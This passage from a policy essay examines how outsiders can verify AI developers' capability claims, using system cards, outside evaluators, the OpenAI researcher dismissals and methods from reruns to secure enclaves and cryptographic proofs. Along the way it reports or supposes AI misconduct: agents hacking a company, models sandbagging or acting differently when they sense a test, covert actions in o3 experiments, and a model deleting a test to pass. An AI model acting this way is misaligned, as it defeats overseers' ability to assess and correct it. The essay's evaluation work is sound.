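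The figures mean little without answers to these questions. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model could have caused such an incident, there may be no others, but if it reviewed a random tenth of them, there would be about 27 more.

A model that the developer uses only internally may have no system card, since it has no launch. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic revealed in a risk report that it had an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Before then, outsiders could not have asked about Model 2 by name. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the model, but its disclosure does not show whether other companies have models they have not mentioned. California should learn something about such models from the summaries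 of internal risks, but the public will not see those summaries.

The reasoning that leads from results to a conclusion is the hardest omission to notice. A developer can list dozens of scores in a system card and conclude that the model is below a danger threshold without explaining which scores would have put it above. NPR notes that system cards often give little detail about how developers reached their results, and quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI research group Transluce as saying transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

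### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, with a system card that makes several claims about danger thresholds. The table shows what Anthropic cites in the executive summary to support each claim.

| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Outside support cited |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not have CB-2 capabilities (help with novel chemical or biological weapons) | It differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in tests and shared several of its weaknesses | None |
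| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI has not doubled the pace of development | Capability tests and internal measures of progress | External testing "consistent with this determination" |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 | None |
| There is no sign that it can develop novel cyberattack capabilities | Results on internal cyber tests | None |

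Anthropic also treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. An inspector has little reason to challenge that claim, because the main consequence of an error would be that Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards than it needed to.

The CB-2 claim is the most complicated because it depends on an earlier judgement about a different model. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, though it acknowledged in that model's card that this was somewhat uncertain. It then found that Opus 5.5 performed similarly and had not improved on several of the weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The comparison is informative, but it cannot make the new conclusion more certain than the old one, so an inspector would need to check the judgement about Mythos 5.1 as well.

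The conclusion also depends on Anthropic's definition of the threshold, which it rewrote in 2026. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report states that Anthropic's models may give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence might have led to the opposite conclusion.

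The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that the change weakens Anthropic's safety policy. He also objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in that model's system card, when the policy itself correctly called it a revision. There may be good reasons for the new definition, since nearly any capable model could "significantly help" somebody. But he is right that a reader who sees "not CB-2" in two successive cards could easily assume it means the same thing in both.

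The card's claim about AI research has some outside support. METR (2026) spent 10 business days testing Opus 5.5 through an API on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But METR states that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The phrase "consistent with this determination" is therefore accurate, but it does not mean that METR confirmed the determination.

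Much of the claim still rests on Anthropic's internal measures, which show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". An invented example shows why outsiders would struggle to check this. Suppose that a company's models are improving 2.4 times as fast as they used to. If extra chips and staff account for a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for the remaining factor of:

> 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6

That is below the threshold. If the chips and staff account for a factor of only 1.1, AI accounts for about 2.2, which is above it. Whether AI's contribution passes the threshold therefore depends on how the company divides the credit, and only the company has the data. Capability tests may not resolve the question either. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning models already score too high for the tests to register improvements. Two models that both score 99% on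 such a test can still differ greatly in ability.

Anthropic's verdict on misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its *Risk Report* (2026), published more than a month before the model's release. The report builds its case from eight main claims, and lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic added new evidence at launch in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which says the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour, covering thousands of simulated scenarios. The post also names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, but METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report.

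The system card includes results for the cyber claim, but they are not reassuring in themselves, because Opus 5.5 equalled or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test. Anthropic carefully limits this comparison to the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". It may have run no others, but an inspector should ask whether it did.

The card also includes results that make the model look bad. As an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training, so refusals were less likely to hide its ability. A developer that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left these results out.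 Including them makes the rest of the card somewhat more credible, although it does not verify the CB-2 judgement.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator could supply what a system card omits, but the developer decides what the evaluator sees and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes. METR's recent work for two developers shows how much these terms vary.

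| Evaluation | What METR saw | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | A non-disclosure agreement, with review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The model, through an API for 10 business days, among other evidence | METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text |
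| Section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR published both its original review and an updated one |

The terms for the February report are the most useful to readers. METR (2026) explains that each review has an appendix describing what changed after the first version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence. For Opus 5.5, by contrast, outsiders see only the final text and cannot compare it with the draft, though Anthropic's edits may have been trivial and METR approved the result.

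Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. According to NPR, METR said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR takes no other payment from them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. O'Brien likewise argues that evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings, to deal with evaluation awareness.

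In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to check that it had done so. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he said that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also expand outside evaluators' access.

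The first embedded evaluators at Anthropic come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. But he also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. These concerns conflict, because auditors who talk to employees every day will get to know them. Rotating the auditors might help, but they would then know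 less about the company.

Another possible problem is that models might behave slightly better for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and systems, than for the public. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

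Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. Access alone does not guarantee them. The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment had the company's source code for years but still could not confirm that it matched the software in use. METR had only 10 business days of API access to Opus 5.5, yet it told readers which two questions it was trying to answer and which it was not. Anthropic's or OpenAI's pledge should therefore not count as support for any claim in a system card until the evaluators have reported on that claim.

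### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their main technical contact at OpenAI.

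The researchers say the official reasons were a pretext. In posts quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired because he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

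Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, and denied doing so. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she replied that she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. The three warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

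OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers published. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the researchers that being able to monitor models is important, and repeated the company's commitment to embedded assessors. METR declined to comment.

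thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. OpenAI did go on to announce four embedded assessors in November, which makes it less likely that it was using the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside evaluation altogether. The announcement does not show why it dismissed the three.

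Whoever is right, evaluators are affected to some extent, because an OpenAI employee who gets a question from an assessor now has to guess how much it is safe to say. The company could reduce the problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors and naming someone who can approve uncertain cases. This would protect the company's secrets and make a pretext easier to spot.

### Why developers withhold information

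Developers usually cite misuse, security or commercial secrecy as reasons for leaving information out. In a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The Seoul commitments contain similar exceptions.

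Developers have the strongest case for withholding information that could be misused, such as Heron 3's 200 virology questions. Publishing the questions might also let later models learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. The developer can still publish the number of questions, the score, the elicitation method and the human comparison without causing either problem. An inspector should be suspicious if the developer cites misuse as a reason for omitting those.

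A company can be justified in withholding details of how it protects its model weights or monitors its agents, because intruders could use that information. Redactions can cover an entire appendix. In the table of contents of one risk report, Anthropic lists an appendix only as "Appendix redacted", between appendices on protection levels and the security of model weights. Its position suggests that it is about security, but a reader cannot be sure.

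Of the reasons for withholding information, commercial secrecy is the hardest for outsiders to assess. The disadvantages of disclosure fall on the developer while the public gets most of the benefit, so a company deciding what to disclose has an obvious bias toward withholding. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo went further, saying that a developer that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

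Chiodo's objection goes too far, because publishing everything would sometimes be dangerous. A better test is whether someone independent has seen the full text and can tell readers if the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. Anthropic (2025) did something close to this with its pilot risk report, giving METR all the redacted text and asking it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This does the company little harm if it trusts the reviewer to keep a secret. By contrast, The Next Web reports that the August 2026 report contained a redacted incident that had been read and judged by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

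Developers also have a reason to withhold information that they seldom give, which is that openness invites criticism. Outsiders could object to Anthropic's new weapons threshold because the company had published both the old and new versions, and they could ask about 141,006 evaluation runs because it had given the number. A developer that published neither its thresholds nor its run counts would have faced fewer awkward questions in 2026, and it has little reason to publish more unless inspectors follow up on what it left out.

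## Methods for checking a declared capability

An inspector can check a declared capability in roughly six ways, which the table lists in order of the access they need. The last is unusual because the developer has to set up a good deal, but the inspector may see very little.

| Method | Access the inspector needs | What the declaration must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the declared tests | A customer account | Model version, questions, harness, settings, number of attempts and scoring rule |
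| Set new tests | A customer account and unpublished questions | A description of the ability precise enough to write new questions for |
| Try to get a higher score | More time, fewer safeguards and perhaps further training | The declared level, and the prompts, tools and computing behind it |
| Read logs and transcripts | The developer's records | How many runs there were, including discarded ones, and who wrote the logs |
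| Examine the model's internals | Its raw reasoning and internal activity | Which internal checks the developer made, and what it found |
| Test a model fixed in advance | A secure enclave or a cryptographic proof | A hash of the model, published before the test |

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives three conditions for an evaluation that rival states could trust, and no single method meets all of them. The inspector must test the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

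### Rerunning the declared tests

Some declarations make it easy to rerun an evaluation. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the model's exact identifier and states that, unless otherwise noted, scores come from single attempts with default sampling settings and "high thinking". Anyone with an account could run a public test the same way.

Outsiders cannot exactly reproduce some test setups because the developer used internal software. For example, the scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) are averages of five runs in an internal version of Google's Antigravity harness.

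Before starting, the inspector should decide how closely a rerun must match the declared result. The declared interval for Heron 2, 54% to 68%, allows for chance both in which faults the developer chose and in whether each attempt succeeded. A rerun on the same 200 faults involves only the second source of chance. If Heron 2 always repairs the same 122 faults, every rerun should give exactly 61%, but if it has a 61% chance of repairing each fault, two runs will typically differ by about 5 percentage points. The inspector can find out which case is closer to the truth by running the test several times or by asking the developer which faults Heron 2 repaired.

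Rerunning a test is a good way to catch a developer that published its luckiest score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and published the best result. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high on average. The winning version would tend to score about 6 points lower on a fresh test.

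A successful rerun shows that the model on sale gets about the declared score on those questions. It can also help show that the developer released the model it had tested. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and suggest that evaluators repeat their tests on the released version.

A rerun cannot show whether the model had already seen the questions in training. A dishonest developer could also recognise the inspector's account and connect it to a better model. Buying access through an ordinary customer would make the account harder to recognise.

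### Sampling from a long list of results

A system card may contain too many results for an outsider to rerun them all. Suppose a developer declares 60 results, of which 6 are false, and an inspector reruns 10 at random. (The figures are invented.) The chance that all 10 come from the 54 true results is:

> 54/60 × 53/59 × … × 45/51 ≈ 0.32

The inspector therefore has about a 68% chance of catching at least one false result. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of false results and reruns.

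| False results among the 60 | 10 reruns | 20 reruns | 30 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

Random checks are good at catching widespread errors but can easily miss a single one. If one result, such as a virology score, matters far more than the others, the inspector should always rerun it and sample randomly from the rest. The developer must not know which results the inspector will choose until it has submitted the declaration.

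These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false result. If reruns missed one false result in five because of random error, the 68% would fall to about 59%.

Checking a sample of the declared results tests whether they are correct, not whether the developer declared every result. If the developer ran 61 tests and reported only 60, the inspector would not find the missing result even by rerunning all 60 reported tests.

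To look for omissions, the inspector has to sample from a list other than the declaration, such as the developer's computing records. Suppose these records show 75 tests, the declaration lists 60, and the developer says the other 15 were repeats of declared tests. The inspector could pick 10 of the 75 at random and look for each one in the declaration. If 15 really are missing, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 91%. But this works only if the computing records are complete.

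### Setting new tests

A model trained on the test questions may score well by recalling the answers. Trask and colleagues cite 2024 research that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training data of about half of 31 models. They also cite later work in which leaked questions inflated larger models' scores more.

An inspector can get around this by writing new questions, but then has to show that they are about as hard as the old ones. Suppose Heron 2 repairs 61% of the declared faults and 48% of 200 new ones. The 13-point gap is more than twice the typical random error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the new faults might be harder.

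To check whether the new faults are harder than the declared ones, the inspector can run an older model that was finished before anyone wrote either set. If the older model scores 40% on the declared faults and 39% on the new ones, the two sets are probably similar in difficulty. Heron 2's lower score on the new faults may then mean that it had seen some of the declared faults, or that its developer had tuned the harness to them. If the older model drops from 40% to 28%, the new faults are probably harder, and Heron 2's lower score is little reason for suspicion.

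A good score on new questions written by the inspector is better evidence of the declared ability than a successful rerun of the original test, at least for similar tasks. A poor score on a test of dangerous skills is still ambiguous, because the model may detect the test and perform below its ability.

New questions also stop being new once an inspector uses them. Questions sent through a customer account reach the developer's computers and could end up in training data. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the inspector usually cannot verify this, so it makes sense to hold some questions in reserve.

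### Checking the test itself

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Many developers use such tests to support claims about their models' coding ability, and rerunning a broken test reproduces the error.

Broken tasks can make a model's test score too low or too high. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, of which 60 are broken, and a model correctly solves 112 of the 140 sound ones, or 80%. If the broken tasks reject every answer, the model's score is 112 out of 200, or 56%. If they accept every answer, its score is 172 out of 200, or 86%. The developer could honestly declare either figure, and an inspector who reran the test would confirm it.

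Broken tasks also distort comparisons. If they reject every answer, a model can't legitimately score above 70%, so a score of 75% would suggest that it exploited the scoring or had memorised the expected answers.

An inspector can look for broken tasks by running the scoring program on answers that experts know to be right or wrong. Tasks that every strong model fails, or that even weak models pass, are also worth checking. The inspector should do this before seeing the declared model's results, to avoid blaming the test only when the score is inconvenient. OpenAI's own models are evaluated on the test, so an independent audit of the company's estimate would be useful.

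### Trying to get a higher score

Suppose Heron 3's developer declares that the model cannot answer as many as 120 of the 200 virology questions correctly. An inspector would refute the claim by getting 131 correct answers from the model with a method that does not supply them. A score of only 88 would not confirm it, because someone with better prompts, tools or training data might score higher.

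The inspector starts from the developer's own setup and tries to improve on it. The inspector may give the model more computing time, try other harnesses or use a version with fewer safeguards. They may also train a copy on sample answers, in case the model contains knowledge that does not normally appear in its answers.

The results can make a low ceiling more plausible. If ten hours of work raises the score from 88 to 97, a hundred hours raises it to 101 and a thousand to 102, these methods probably can't raise it much further. But someone may still find a better method, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's harness.

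Another difficulty Scher and Thiergart list is that the developer or the model itself may be underperforming on purpose. They think it may be impossible to prove that anyone has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

Inspectors can test how well they detect hidden abilities. A third party could train a copy of the model to hide a particular ability, and the inspectors could try to recover it without knowing what it was. If they miss it, they have little basis for saying that the original model has no hidden abilities. Finding it is only modestly reassuring, since a real hidden ability might be harder to uncover.

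The developer can also report a specific test result that someone could verify, such as "Three specialists with 500 hours, these tools and permission to retrain the model got no more than 102 correct answers", instead of a claim that no one could verify, such as "Heron 3 cannot design viruses". A regulator can also see from the test result how much effort the conclusion is based on.

Evidence from outside the laboratory may reveal that a state has declared too low a level of capability. Scher and Thiergart expect that a powerful system in wide use would have visible economic effects, but they warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

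### Reading logs and transcripts

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google said the final run needed no further human guidance or corrections, but it did not define what counted as intervention or say how many attempts came before it.

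Google also noted that students often build simple operating systems and that such code is easy to find online, but it did not report checking whether the agents had copied any. It released a short video but not the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check for copying either. Rabanser and colleagues credit Google with publishing the cost and the total number of tokens used, 2.6 billion, which many similar announcements leave out.

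An inspector with the logs could have searched for downloads of existing code, counted the restarts and looked for messages from people. The steps are similar for an ordinary test. The inspector matches every declared success to a transcript, checks that the scoring rule was applied as declared, looks for cheating, and asks for the runs that the developer discarded.

Transcripts can show how a model reached its score, which a rerun cannot. If Heron 2 repaired a fault by deleting the test that exposed it, the total would still be 122, and only someone reading the transcript would notice.

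The developer usually writes the logs and could edit them. An inspector can compare them with records the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's bills, or rerun a few steps to see whether the model produces similar output. Even authentic logs may omit important information, because a model does not always write down why it did something.

### Looking inside the model

Some evidence is available only to inspectors who can read or change a model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes experiments on OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

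That is much better evidence than a model's remark that it seems to be in a test, because it shows that the belief changes what the model does. An inspector could check Heron 3's virology score the same way. If the score rose once the model no longer treated the questions as a test, the declared 88 would be too low. Customers cannot do this because it requires editing the model's reasoning as it works.

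Inspectors can also examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. Anthropic found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's activations that it recognised an evaluation in 6.5% of cases, but the model said so in only 0.8%. According to Apollo Research, a newer Anthropic tool found such signs 16% of the time, even when the model never mentioned being evaluated. These figures come from different methods and nobody knows the true rate, so they cannot show how much each tool misses.

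Finding no sign of deception in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model is not being deceptive. The most useful result is a sign of deception that the inspector can confirm by changing the model and watching its behaviour.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get a model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain the model. It also argues that outsiders should get the equivalent of any access the developer's own staff used. Apollo evaluates models itself and would benefit from this, but the o3 experiment supports its case.

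### Testing a fixed model in a secure enclave

Every method so far leaves some doubt about which model the inspector tested. Heron 3's developer can reduce this doubt by publishing a hash of the model's weights before the test. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the developer later swaps in another model, that model's hash will not match the published one.

Someone still has to compute the hash and run the test honestly. One option is to do both in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign hashes of the software it has loaded, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*.

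Trask and colleagues describe a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets:

1. The developer and the inspector agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave.
2. Both check the attestation to make sure that the machine is running the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the model and the inspector sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out if the software can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations.
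5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it. They then shut it down.

OpenMined ran its trial with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which only 71 seconds was machine time.

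In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a company's private model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI tested it with questions that no model had processed before, covering dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and AVERI staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a test with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

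The trial shows that two organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but it did not remove the need to trust Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's software from its source code, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

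Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested. Using an enclave was still better than sending Google the questions in plain text, but an inspector who distrusted Google would want someone else to host the machine.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype that links a test result to the model customers use. A secure enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the score. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave checks that it is running the model with the same hash and signs the reply. British inspectors could not confirm that the Huawei code they reviewed was the code running in deployed equipment. The prototype would solve the equivalent problem for AI models, at least when the developer is willing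 to serve customers from enclaves.

Their prototype was slow because it used ordinary processors. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. An audit of a compressed model could therefore understate what the original can do.

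Newer chips should add much less overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% for the H100, which comes from Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's protection worked with only one chip at a time. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now claims support for up to eight, at up to 98% of normal speed, but the largest models need more than eight.

Checking a declared capability may be limited mainly by people's time. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Tests between states also raise a security problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government with physical access to the chips might be able to break into them.

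### Replacing the enclave with a cryptographic proof

A developer can avoid relying on an enclave by producing a mathematical proof that the model with the published fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without having the model. But making the proof takes far more computing than answering the question.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) described testing on whole datasets as requiring a lot of computation, because each question needs its own proof. Measurements in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, suggest that proofs now require much less computation. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

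| System | Model | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, three sizes | 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on ordinary processors | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one graphics chip | Solberg |
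| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, on one graphics chip | Solberg |

The hardware and the exact claims proved differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

At Sable's reported price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving 200 of Heron 3's answers to virology questions, each 4,096 tokens long, would cost about $13 and take one chip about five hours. That assumes Heron 3 is no larger than Qwen2.5-32B. Heron 2's software test allowed 2 million tokens for each of 200 faults, or 400 million in total. At the same rate, the proofs would cost about $6,250 and take one chip 105 days. The real cost would be higher, because proving gets harder as the text gets longer, and Solberg's longest measured text was 16,384 tokens.

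Sable proves a whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is meant for commercial services, fixes the weights when the developer publishes the model. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

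Exact proofs also require exact arithmetic. Models normally use rounded decimals, and the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable therefore converts the model to whole numbers first. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. On two standard tests, other converted models scored within 1.7 points of their originals. The proof applies only to the converted model, so a developer that sells the original has not proved anything about its product.

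*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It is faster because it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how well different computations can be told apart.

Enclaves and proofs address Scher and Thiergart's first two conditions, that the right model is tested and that secrets stay safe. Scher and Thiergart consider these conditions nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations. Their third condition, that the test measures the right thing, remains a long-term scientific problem. For example, a flawless proof that Heron 3 answered 88 questions correctly would not show that it had tried to answer the other 112.

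### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

Inspectors learn most from transcripts and model internals, which are also what developers most want to protect. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a similar conflict to explain why arms control is rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their argument that a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building.

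In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, and Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation.

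Capability tests create the same conflict for both sides. An inspector from a rival state would learn Heron 3's strengths and weaknesses, which might help that state defend against it. The developer's government would learn from the inspector's questions which abilities the rival feared most.

Daley proposes that monitoring should have "filterability": inspectors should be able to get the answer about compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He is discussing an agreement on declaring large training runs, but the idea suits capability tests too. For example, an enclave that reports only whether Heron 3 answered at least 120 questions correctly is a simple filter.

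But small disclosures can add up. If the inspector could choose a new threshold each time, eight yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify any score from 0 to 200, because each answer can halve the remaining range. An agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as what each one reveals.

Daley doubts that filtering would fully work between states, and calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring of advanced computing could achieve full filtering against a state. An inspector could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, or store the data until better AI could analyse it. The agreement would not restrict what intelligence agencies inferred from other sources.

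He also expects the two problems to worsen each other. A state that fears spying releases less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can catch more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so a technically stronger monitor could make an agreement harder to reach.

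He wants experts from both sides to test in advance what each method detects and what information it leaks, and to publish the uncertainty in their results. New demands for access would then have to be backed by tested evidence. He expects this to slow the cycle but not end it. That seems realistic, because no test can settle how much risk a government should accept.

The conflict is milder between a company and its evaluator than between rival states. A developer can sue an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can give a trusted person the transcripts that an enclave would hide. A state has no such remedy against a rival's intelligence service, so it needs technical filters more, though it also has more reason to doubt them.

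## Whether a partial disclosure is a basis for verification or a failure

An inspector who receives a partial declaration has to decide whether to start checking what was declared or report a failure to declare the rest. Colin Powell did both with Iraq's declaration. At a press conference transcribed in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002), he called the omissions "another material breach" of Iraq's obligations, then said the next step was to "continue to audit and examine" the document.

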